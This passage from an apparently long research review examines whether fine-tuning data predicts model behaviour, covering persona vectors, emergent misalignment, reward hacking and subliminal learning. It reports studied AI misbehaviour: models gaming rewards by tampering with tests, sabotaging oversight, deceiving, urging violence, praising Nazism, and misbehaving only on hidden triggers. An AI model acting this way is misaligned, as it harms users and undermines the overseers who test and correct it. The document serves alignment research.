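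Similarly, DPO might have much the same effects with most preference datasets, such as more formatting and fewer refusals. If so, a high correlation within one run would not help a developer choose between two datasets. One could test this by comparing the forecast from Dolci with the changes in a model trained on another dataset. If the correlation hardly fell, the forecast would contain little information specific to Dolci. Sun and colleagues' experiments on other datasets are some evidence against this explanation, because safety rose in some runs and fell in others, and their method often predicted the direction.

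If the 265 values mostly move together, they also provide far fewer than 265 independent tests. All of them depend on one dataset and one starting model. Chen and colleagues' original work on persona vectors came closer to the design of genetic studies, because it compared the effects of several datasets on the same trait. But as *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* notes, this requires training the model on known datasets before forecasting the effect of a new one, just as geneticists need people of known height before they can predict the height of others.

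The same distinction applies to forecasts of ability. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted how fine-tuning on 817 mathematics problems would affect a model's performance in other subjects. They put a few of the worked solutions in the prompt and recorded which autoencoder features changed. In one model, the 100 features that changed most included 57 of the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning. The forecasts correlated with the actual changes in performance at more than 0.7 in each of three models, but again the comparison was between subjects within a run.

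### How good a forecast could be

A correlation is easier to judge if one knows the highest value that a forecast could realistically reach. An online report on the values of language models, titled *may research note*, estimates this by training more models. Its author chose nine rules from the published guidelines of AI companies, such as not telling white lies and not using stereotypes, and used DPO to train a separate copy of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 on each. The next step was to measure how training on one rule affected the other eight. The effect of training on rule *i* on obedience to rule *j* is

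*M(i, j) = [a(i, j) − a(∅, j)] / [1 − a(∅, j)]*

where *a(i, j)* is how often the trained model follows rule *j* and *a(∅, j)* is how often the original model does. If the rate rises from 60% to 80%, *M* is 0.5, because training has closed half of the remaining gap. Nine rules give 72 pairs of different rules.

The forecast for each pair was the similarity between the persona vectors of the two rules. Its correlation with the measured effects was well below what additional training runs achieved:

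| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the measured effects |
|---|---|
| Similarity of persona vectors | 0.32 |
| Training a different model on the same rules | about 0.63 |
| Training the same model on a different split of the data | 0.8 |

The 0.8 is a rough upper limit, because repeating the experiment with a different selection of examples did not reproduce the results exactly, and no forecast could be expected to do much better than a repeat. The 0.63 is a more practical target, since a developer could try out a dataset on one model before using it on another. Persona vectors reached about half of that without any training on the rules. They did better than text embeddings, but part of the advantage may come from using the same method to generate the prompts for the vectors and for the test.

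These pairs involve nine training datasets, so the forecast has to distinguish between datasets as well as between traits. That may be one reason the correlation is lower than 0.741. The forecast also can't capture asymmetric effects, because the similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions. Training on honesty, for example, could affect stereotyping more than training on stereotyping affects honesty. With only 72 pairs, the estimate is imprecise. Even if the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.5.

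### Training models to make the forecast

Researchers can also train a language model to predict the effects of training, instead of using a fixed formula. In one project, they fine-tuned each copy of a model on bad advice in one of 100 areas, such as careers or personal finance, and recorded how it answered questions in the other areas. They then trained a forecaster on half of the areas. For example, the forecaster received a few examples of bad career advice, followed by a question about investment, and had to predict the answer given by the copy trained on career advice.

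The forecaster with 4 billion parameters predicted the harmfulness of answers in new areas better than simpler methods did, but the one with half a billion did not. The task was also fairly easy, because a person who had seen a few examples would probably guess that bad advice in one area leads to bad advice in others. The researchers wanted to test the forecaster on results that would surprise people, but could not reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

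Reading the training data may not reveal some of its effects. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither leading language models nor human annotators could effectively identify the signals behind certain unintended behaviours. Its method uses the model's internal representation of the dataset. According to *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, the forecaster adds this representation to the model's activations and then asks the model questions, such as what its favourite animal is. The forecaster therefore has to know in advance which behaviour to ask about.

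*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far, with more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The forecaster estimates the probability that training a given model on a given dataset will meaningfully increase a given failure. To score well, it must therefore distinguish between datasets and between models, which is not necessary for a high correlation within one run. Leading language models did poorly when simply asked for a forecast. The researchers' own method did well above chance, and beat both a model trained specifically for the task and a simple forecaster that could see how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data. The benchmark covers only supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers do not yet consider the forecasts reliable enough to guide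 the choice of training data.

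## Emergent misalignment, which experts did not predict

Fine-tuning can change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the training data. In the best-known case, made public in February 2025, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. As expected, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests. But it also suggested that a user with marital problems consider hiring a hitman, wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and praised Nazi ideology.

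Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, call this effect emergent misalignment. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and the team counted coherent answers below 30 as misaligned. On a selected set of ordinary questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned and none of the original model's were. Models trained similarly on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models still mostly refused such requests, so the change differs from the loss of refusals that DPO caused in Olmo.

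The effect depends on the starting model. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. "Emergent" refers to this growth with model size and ability. A developer who trained only GPT-4o-mini on the insecure code would have concluded that the training was harmless.

Betley and colleagues trained several copies for most comparisons, from three for GPT-4.1 to ten for GPT-4o, so the effect is not due to a single seed. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, they plot the range over five seeds throughout training. The models trained on secure and insecure code began to diverge after about 40 steps, but even at the end fewer than one answer in ten was misaligned. They do not calculate what share of the variance is due to the seed.

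Training on bad advice misaligns many models more than training on insecure code does. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* introduced three datasets containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Training on them produced misalignment rates of up to 40%.

### The survey

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the result, and those researchers did not expect it. Owain Evans, who supervised the work, called this "a little survey" in an interview with 80,000 Hours and said he knew of no theory that had predicted such generalisation. The team also wrote in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that, as far as it knew, nobody had predicted the result.

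After publication, a number of people on Twitter said that they had expected the result. *On Emergent Misalignment* doubts that most of them had. They argued that a model trained to harm users in one area will naturally harm them in others. That sounds reasonable, but the same argument seems to apply to the models trained to comply with harmful requests, which did not become broadly misaligned. It would also have been reasonable to expect that training a model only on code would change only its code. A forecaster would have had to choose between these arguments before seeing which one fit the result.

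### Why training finds the general solution

A model can fit a dataset of bad medical advice by giving bad advice only on medical questions, or by becoming harmful in general. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) built models of both kinds to find out why training favours the generally harmful kind.

It was surprisingly hard to train a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. After ordinary fine-tuning, a model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. When good advice on other subjects was mixed in, the model still became broadly misaligned even if only a sixth of the data was bad advice. With twelve times as much good advice as bad, it showed little broad misalignment, but it also hardly learned to give bad medical advice.

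The researchers therefore added a penalty to the training objective:

*total loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ · KL*

Here *KL* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model's predictions on questions outside medicine, and *λ* sets how strongly training penalizes that divergence. With a large *λ*, the researchers obtained a model that gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a smaller *λ*, some models also seemed to be misaligned only on medicine, but the general misalignment reappeared when the researchers scaled up the weights that fine-tuning had added.

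They then compared the two solutions in two ways. Efficiency means achieving a low loss with a small change to the weights. To measure it, they multiplied the added weights by different factors and recorded the loss on the medical data each time. The general solution reached a lower loss, typically with a smaller change. Stability means that the loss rises slowly when noise disturbs the weights. They replaced the added weights *x* with

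*x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y*

where *y* is random noise at right angles to *x*. With *ε* = 0.6, for instance, *x′* keeps 80% of the original weights and adds 60% of the noise. At every noise level, the narrow solution lost more. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow models also turned into generally misaligned ones.

The general solution fits the medical data better, which is odd because the narrow one was made for exactly that task. One possible reason, so far untested, is that a narrow model has to recognise medical questions, and a rare mistake is heavily penalised. Suppose it gives the harmful word in the training data a probability of 90% in 95 cases out of 100, but only 1% in the five cases where it fails to recognise the subject. A general model gives that word 75% every time. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 86%, but so is its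 loss (the average of −ln *p*), at 0.33 compared with 0.29 for the general model. One objection is that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, so such mistakes should hardly ever happen.

These measures test what is simple for a network more directly than intuition about which rule is shorter in English. They do not explain why pretraining gives models such an efficient representation of general harmfulness.

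### A persona from pretraining

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) suggest an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. A model learns to imitate the many kinds of characters in its pretraining text, including villains. A villain is likely to give bad advice, so strengthening that character lowers the loss on a dataset of bad advice. It also makes the model more likely to show the character's other habits.

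Researchers, most of them at OpenAI, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight areas, such as law, car maintenance and mathematics, with 6,000 examples in each. Training on any one area produced broad misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on incorrect car advice proposed robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree.

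To look for the character, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and compared activations before and after fine-tuning. They took the thousand features whose activations had increased most and tested each one by adding it to the original model's activations. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the toxic persona, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other strong features involved sarcasm.

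This is good causal evidence that the feature contributes to the behaviour, but weaker evidence for a single evil character, because models trained on different datasets misbehaved in different ways. The insecure-code models talked more about control and privacy violations, for example, and the bad-advice models gave more harmful advice. None of these patterns matched the effect of any one feature.

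Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for its own incorrect answers, and it too became misaligned. This tested whether the fine-tuned model might simply have absorbed an instruction to be wrong, since the bad answers it was trained on came from a language model that had been given that instruction. A reward is only a number, so it carries far less information than an example answer. Some of the models trained this way referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

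### Distance from the training data

A more recent explanation has less to do with character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation, in which a question is more affected the more closely it resembles the training data. For every question, they take the original model's activations at the last token and calculate

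*d(x) = 1 − cos(a(x), μ)*

where *a(x)* is the list of activations and *μ* is the average over the training prompts. The distance is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. No fine-tuning is necessary to calculate it.

They tested this on 12 combinations of a model and a harmful dataset, using 822 real chatbot prompts that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. The average Spearman correlation between distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers was −0.73. It was −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning created the pattern.

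The −0.73 needs some care, because it does not apply to single prompts. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of at most 20, and correlated the group averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between prompts that distance does not explain. If the relation is roughly linear and the remaining variation is independent from prompt to prompt, then

*r² / (1 − r²) ≈ (1/20) · R² / (1 − R²)*

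where *R* is the correlation for groups of 20 and *r* is the correlation for single prompts. An *R* of −0.73 then corresponds to an *r* of only about −0.23, so distance would explain about 5% of the variance between prompts instead of 53%. Part of the scatter is measurement error, since each prompt had one answer and the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.60. The underlying relation could therefore be stronger than −0.23.

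The figure also comes from whichever layer gave the best correlation in each model. This is a smaller problem, because the correlation was negative across many layers. The choice of distance measure mattered more for one Gemma model trained on insecure code. Straight-line distance reversed the sign of the correlation there, apparently because it mostly reflected the overall size of the activations.

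Another possible confounder is how open-ended a prompt is. "Write me a poem" leaves more room for a harmful answer than "translate this sentence". In the three advice datasets, which account for eight of the 12 combinations, open-ended prompts also tended to lie closer to the training data. The insecure-code dataset did not have this pattern but still gave negative correlations, which suggests that open-endedness is not the whole explanation.

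### The same content in another format

If resemblance to the training data matters, the format of that data should matter too. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. For example, a question about eligibility to donate blood became a request to complete a function. Training on a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also causes emergent misalignment, and they reformatted that dataset too. The advice format produced more misalignment than the code format, and changing the format alone cut the effect by 52.5% on average.

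The format of the test questions also affects how misaligned the answers are. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when they had to write their answers as Python strings. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on number sequences, containing many numbers such as 666, from a model instructed to be evil. Misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same structure as the training examples.

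These results complicate an earlier finding by Soligo and colleagues, that models trained on different harmful datasets converge on one direction in their activations. Li and colleagues compared the directions in models trained on data in different formats:

| Model | Datasets compared | Average similarity of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
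| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

A similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The directions are similar within the advice and chat formats but not reliably outside them. In one test on an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in an insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%.

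Haseeb and Tahir (2026) found more agreement across datasets in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked the attention heads by how strongly each moved the activations towards misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models. Restoring the original output of each model's top five heads reduced misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. But all three datasets consist of advice, so the result is compatible with Li and colleagues' view that the mechanism depends on the data.

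Li and colleagues also reject the persona explanation. When told to be evil, the original models gave more harmful answers than the fine-tuned models, but on average the harm was almost unrelated to distance (a correlation of −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code). This is evidence against a complete switch to an evil character, but it does not rule out a persona feature that becomes more active on some prompts than on others. It also does not explain the results Wang and colleagues got by adding and subtracting the feature.

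### Predicting single questions

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted a fine-tuned model's scores on individual questions, each averaged over 50 or 100 answers. They compared the original model's activations for each question with 150 random directions, and fitted a regression from these values to the scores. On questions left out of the fitting, the regression explained 20 to 50% of the variance, equivalent to correlations of about 0.45 to 0.71.

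That is much better than the estimated 5% for distance, but the comparison is not quite fair. Averaging many answers removes random variation that Li and colleagues' single answers include. The regression also learns from the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, which distance does not require, so it can't be used until the model has been trained and partly tested.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the same data could produce a better-aligned model. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, which vary the size of the weight updates during training. If training could reach more than one solution, some schedule might have produced a model that learned the advice equally well but remained better aligned elsewhere. They found no such model. The apparent differences between runs shrank as they added test questions, so these were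 mostly sampling noise. This fits the finding that the general solution is stable, though a few schedules on one dataset cannot rule out other solutions.

Most of the harmful datasets were written by language models, so the effect might have been peculiar to synthetic text. To test this, Zhang and colleagues also trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment. The most upvoted answers did too, to a lesser degree, though a developer would have been unlikely to flag them as dangerous.

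### How brittle the effect is

Small changes to a question can also greatly change how harmful the answers are. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight original questions. Across 200 additions, the average harmfulness of the answers to the same question varied by 51 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Distance from the training data did not predict these differences. A direction fitted to the harmfulness scores predicted them better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75. If random tokens can change the answers this much, eight questions are a poor basis for measuring a disposition.

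Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, criticise the evidence more generally. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The effect appeared, but at first it seemed very easy to reverse, because about 40 examples of safe advice realigned the model and it then stayed aligned when they trained it on risky advice again. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the realigned model could become misaligned again. They also found that the sudden turn in the added weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently coincide with misaligned behaviour.

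Wang and colleagues had reported a similarly quick recovery, in which about 120 examples of secure code realigned GPT-4o. The problem with answer lengths was in Rao and colleagues' own dataset, so it does not refute that result, but it is a good reason to repeat Wang and colleagues' experiment with matched lengths. Rao and colleagues call the effect brittle, although they did reproduce it. They used only one base model. Their main criticism is that superficial features of the data matter a great deal, which is consistent with the 52.5% drop from a change of format.

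### Explanation and prediction

The explanations differ in what a forecaster would need to have:

| Researchers | Information needed | What it can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues | Finished narrow and general models | Nothing before training |
| Wang and colleagues | Activations of a fine-tuned model | Whether that kind of training leads to misalignment |
| Zhang and colleagues | Activations of the original model, and some scores of the fine-tuned one | Scores on the remaining questions |
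| Li and colleagues | Activations of the original model | Which questions will change most |

Distance is the only measure available before training, and it cannot show whether a dataset is harmful. The main version uses activations for the training questions, not the answers. Good and bad medical advice in reply to the same questions would therefore give identical distances, although only the bad advice makes a model misaligned. A forecaster who already knows that the answers will cause harm can use distance to predict where it will be worst.

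The persona feature comes closer to an early warning. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona was already more active, though the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health data or 75% of the code was bad. An alarm at 5% would have correctly predicted the effect of adding more of the same data, even though it would have been a false alarm for that model.

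Wang and colleagues chose the toxic persona feature because they knew which behaviour they were trying to explain. When they ranked features only by how much they changed on the training data, it was still among the top 100. Someone who had read through those 100 features in 2024 might have suspected the problem, but none of these methods could have predicted that GPT-4o would give harmful answers 20% of the time.

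### Reward hacking and the changed prompt

Reward hacking is a test of how well the earlier results generalize. It means getting a high score in training by exploiting a loophole, for example by tampering with the tests a program has to pass. Someone who knew about the insecure-code results in early 2025 might have predicted that learning to cheat would also lead to broader misalignment.

Anthropic reported such a case later that year, which Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) summarise in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The company trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from its real training process. Models that discovered reward hacks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations, though nobody had given them harmful answers to imitate.

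In other experiments the effect was smaller. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no misaligned answers on their main test. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, also found low rates of misalignment on all but one of their tests. The prediction was therefore right about the direction of the effect, but whether the result looked like broad misalignment depended on the training process and the test.

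Anthropic also found that it could limit the spread by telling the model in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable, a method now usually called inoculation prompting. The model still learns to hack, but it is much less likely to become misaligned elsewhere. Betley and colleagues had seen something similar with insecure code. The same answers did not produce similar misalignment when the users in the training data explicitly asked for vulnerable code, for instance for teaching. They hypothesise that the model generalises from the intention behind an answer as well as from its content. Code with a hidden flaw looks malicious unless the user asked for the flaw, in which case it looks helpful.

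Geneticists would call this an interaction, like the one between phenylketonuria and diet. Training GPT-4o on insecure code raises misalignment by about 20 percentage points when the users in the training data make ordinary requests, but hardly at all when they ask for insecure code. In Lewontin's equation, this difference belongs to *GE*, the term for particular combinations of genotype and environment. If the prompts count as part of the training setup, the closer parallel is epistasis, because both causes are then part of the genotype. Either way, a developer would get the wrong result by scoring each training answer separately and adding up the effects.

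The remedy may not be reliable. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, the average misalignment rate was highest when the prompt asked the model to hack, the opposite of what Anthropic found. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the study. According to the reply, the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

A model can also seem fixed because the tests omit the conditions that bring out the problem. Betley and colleagues trained models that gave misaligned answers only when a particular trigger, such as a certain word, appeared in the user's message. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can leave a model with emergent misalignment that appears only in response to such triggers. The norm of reaction was meant to address this difficulty, since a trait absent in one environment may appear in another. An inoculated model tested only with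 ordinary prompts may look safe but still misbehave when a user's request resembles the training prompt.

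## Number sequences that pass a preference from one model to another

A careful reader could notice the bad advice or flawed code in the datasets that cause emergent misalignment. In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also acquire a trait from lists of numbers that seem unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

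### Owls in lists of numbers

The experiment uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives a system prompt, a standing instruction such as "You love owls", and then continues short lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the teacher continues 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 with 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. A filter discards every answer that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. The researchers fine-tune the student, which never sees the system prompt, to give the teacher's remaining answers. They then ask it for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

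According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, students in the original study named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% without the owl data. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or simple mathematical reasoning. Training on any list of numbers might shift a model's answers, so the usual control is a student trained on lists from the same model without the animal prompt. The effect became much weaker when Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all the answers, which kept the same numbers but destroyed their order.

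A misaligned teacher can pass on its misalignment in the same way. Nature Asia's *人工知能*, a press summary in Japanese, reports that students trained on such a teacher's numbers gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Betley and colleagues did not remove such numbers in their experiment with number sequences.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complicated traits. They made a teacher cheat in a chess environment where a player can win only by hacking the game. A student trained on the teacher's number lists tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for the control students. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with male names. In both experiments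 the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 likeliest tokens at each position, which contain more information than the numbers alone.

### Why the starting weights matter

The owl preference passed from one copy of GPT-4.1 to another but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights.

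Suppose that training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount *Δ*. Let *J* be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *JΔ*, and one step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by

*δ = η JᵀJΔ*

where *η* is the step size and *Jᵀ* is the table with its rows and columns exchanged. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, call this the core of the theorem. The overlap between the two changes is

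*Δ · δ = η |JΔ|²*

which cannot be negative because it is a square. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it. If the teacher's change was itself a small step that lowered some loss, such as the loss on owl questions, the student's step will not raise that loss and will usually lower it. None of this depends on the subject of the training data.

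For example, suppose a model has two weights and one output, which rises by 3 per unit of the first weight and by 1 per unit of the second. If the teacher's weights change by (0.1, 0.2), its output rises by 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the weights of a student with the same starting point change by 0.1 × 0.5 × (3, 1), or (0.15, 0.05). The overlap with the teacher's change is 0.025. A second student starts from different weights that give the same output, but there the output rises by 3 per unit of the first weight and falls by 2 per unit of the second. Its weights change by (0.15, −0.1), and the overlap is −0.005. This student also gets closer to the teacher's output, but its weights move slightly against the direction of the teacher's change.

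The theorem assumes that both models take a single small step, and that the teacher's change has some effect on the outputs the student copies. It doesn't guarantee that later steps will keep the same direction, or that the trait will become strong enough to measure. In Zhang and Chen's experiments, students inherited less once the teacher had moved too far from the shared starting point. Cloud and colleagues used both fine-tuned teachers and teachers that only had a system prompt. The theorem applies directly only to the fine-tuned ones, because a system prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights.

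### Learning digits from noise

An experiment with a small image classifier illustrates the theorem. Kitkana and Arora repeated it with 100 seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). Their network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights and learns to copy only the three extra outputs, on 60,000 images of random noise.

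The student was trained without any digits or labels, but it classified 55% of the test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 76% across seeds. The extra outputs and the digit outputs depend on the same hidden layers, so copying one set also changes the other.

Kitkana and Arora also checked whether the theorem's explanation holds over many steps of training. They compared the direction of each update with the direction that would most improve digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the overlap was positive in 78% of steps. When they removed the overlapping part of each update, the student copied the extra outputs just as well but recognised only 10% of the digits, so the small overlap caused nearly all of the effect.

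Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, found that students in this kind of experiment need the same initial weights as the teacher, and that more passes to the student when there are more extra outputs. But sharing initial weights is not always enough. Zhang and Chen taught a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then had the student copy only the teacher's outputs for handwritten digits. In a narrow network, the student made the error about 41% as often as the teacher. In two convolutional networks, a common design for images, almost nothing passed, apparently because the teacher's digit outputs hardly changed when it learned the error.

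### The same data in different models

The same list of numbers can therefore make one model favour owls and leave another unaffected. Reading the data is not enough to predict its effect, so a forecast based on visible content, such as the fiction-framed requests in Olmo's preference data, would not work here. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a test in which a language model saw examples of such lists and searched for a prompt that could explain them. The model did not name the right animal in any of 20 runs.

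The closest parallel in genetics is again epistasis, because the data and the starting model are both part of the training setup. For example, silencing the gene *skn-1* affected gut development very differently in different strains of worm.

The comparison fails in at least two ways. The number lists work because a copy of the student's own starting model generated them, whereas a mutation is not designed for the genome in which it occurs. Also, for traits such as height, a variant's effect usually depends only partly on genetic background and is fairly similar across ancestries, but changing the model often removes nearly all of the number lists' effect.

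### Transfer between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the shared-start condition most directly. They used Pythia models with 160 million parameters, some of which shared initial random weights or the order of their pretraining data. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, using many different settings, and counted the students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control did.

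| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The theorem requires the models to have the same weights at the start of fine-tuning, and only the first row meets this condition. Models with the same initial random weights have already diverged by then if they saw the pretraining data in a different order. Transfer still occurs without a shared start, but it is far weaker. Some of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after training long enough to harm the students' general language ability. In a second family, based on OLMo, sharing the initial random weights gave no advantage over sharing the pretraining text.

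These results count against the strict claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that transfer requires shared initial weights because the teacher behaves much like a random network. Tang and colleagues also found that some models pass on a preference well but acquire one poorly, and others the reverse. For checkpoints of a single pretraining run, they modeled transfer as the sender's ability to pass on a preference multiplied by the receiver's ability to acquire one, with a correction for how close the checkpoints were. This formula explained 90 to 97% of the variation in transfer between held-out pairs, but a forecaster would first have to measure transfer between many other pairs to use it.

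Ordinary text carries preferences between model families more easily than number sequences do. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text could transfer a positive attitude toward Catholicism, Stalin or New York City. However, according to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found that such text contains subtle traces of the preference, which human readers and language models can often identify.

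Merely selecting from existing data can also transmit a trait. Hu and colleagues used a small OLMo model to score 740,000 preference pairs by how much a prompt for flattery increased the model's preference for the chosen response. They then trained five student models on the top 25,000 pairs with DPO. All five became more flattering, including models from the Llama and Qwen families. Earlier work had found that pairs selected this way look unrelated to the prompt.

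### Competing explanations

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular fine-tuning shortcut that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank sets how many independent directions the addition to each weight matrix can use. The researchers found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none when they trained all the weights.

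Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison but chose the best learning rate for each rank. Transfer then fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student named cats 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% of the time with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning did transfer the preference when there was much more data, and Tang and colleagues also found transfer with full fine-tuning, so the effect is not just an artefact of LoRA. But the same data and starting model can give 3% or 87%, so a forecaster also needs to know the training method.

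The system prompt used in the test also matters. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student named wolves 97.9% of the time under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's usual one, compared with 8.9% before training. Anyone who tested it only under the usual prompt would have concluded that training had made it dislike wolves.

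Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns a direction in its activations, much like a persona vector. They calculated the average shift that the animal prompt causes in the teacher's activations. When they added this shift to a model without the prompt, the model generated numbers that transferred the preference. Removing the shift from a prompted teacher prevented nearly all transfer. The shift also helped to predict which of 16 animals a student would come to favour. The stronger the preference it produced in the original model, the stronger the trained student's preference tended to be (ρ = 0.75), and preferences did not transfer for the four animals where the shift had no effect.

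A single direction does not seem to explain every case. Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on ordinary answers from a teacher that was good at counting letters, and the student's accuracy on that task rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best direction they could find raised it only to 48.8%. In Tang and colleagues' Pythia models, the strength of the teacher's preference accounted for most of the relation between such directions and transfer.

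### Data2Behavior

The forecast in Blank and colleagues' experiment requires the teacher's prompt, which a developer who downloads a dataset will not have. *From Data to Behavior*, published in February 2026, uses only the data and the model that will be trained on it. The researchers call the task Data2Behavior. Their method averages the model's activations at the last token of each training example and adds the result to its activations while it answers test questions:

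*ã = a + αh*

Here *a* stands for the normal activations at one layer, *h* is the average over the training data at that layer, and *α* sets the strength. If the model then names pandas more often, the forecast is that training will have the same effect. On Qwen3-14B, the forecast took about 450 seconds, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 seconds for the fine-tuning.

The researchers tested the method on two Qwen models and one Gemma model, with data that had passed screening for any mention of the target. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, as the percentage of answers that named the target:

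| Target | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |

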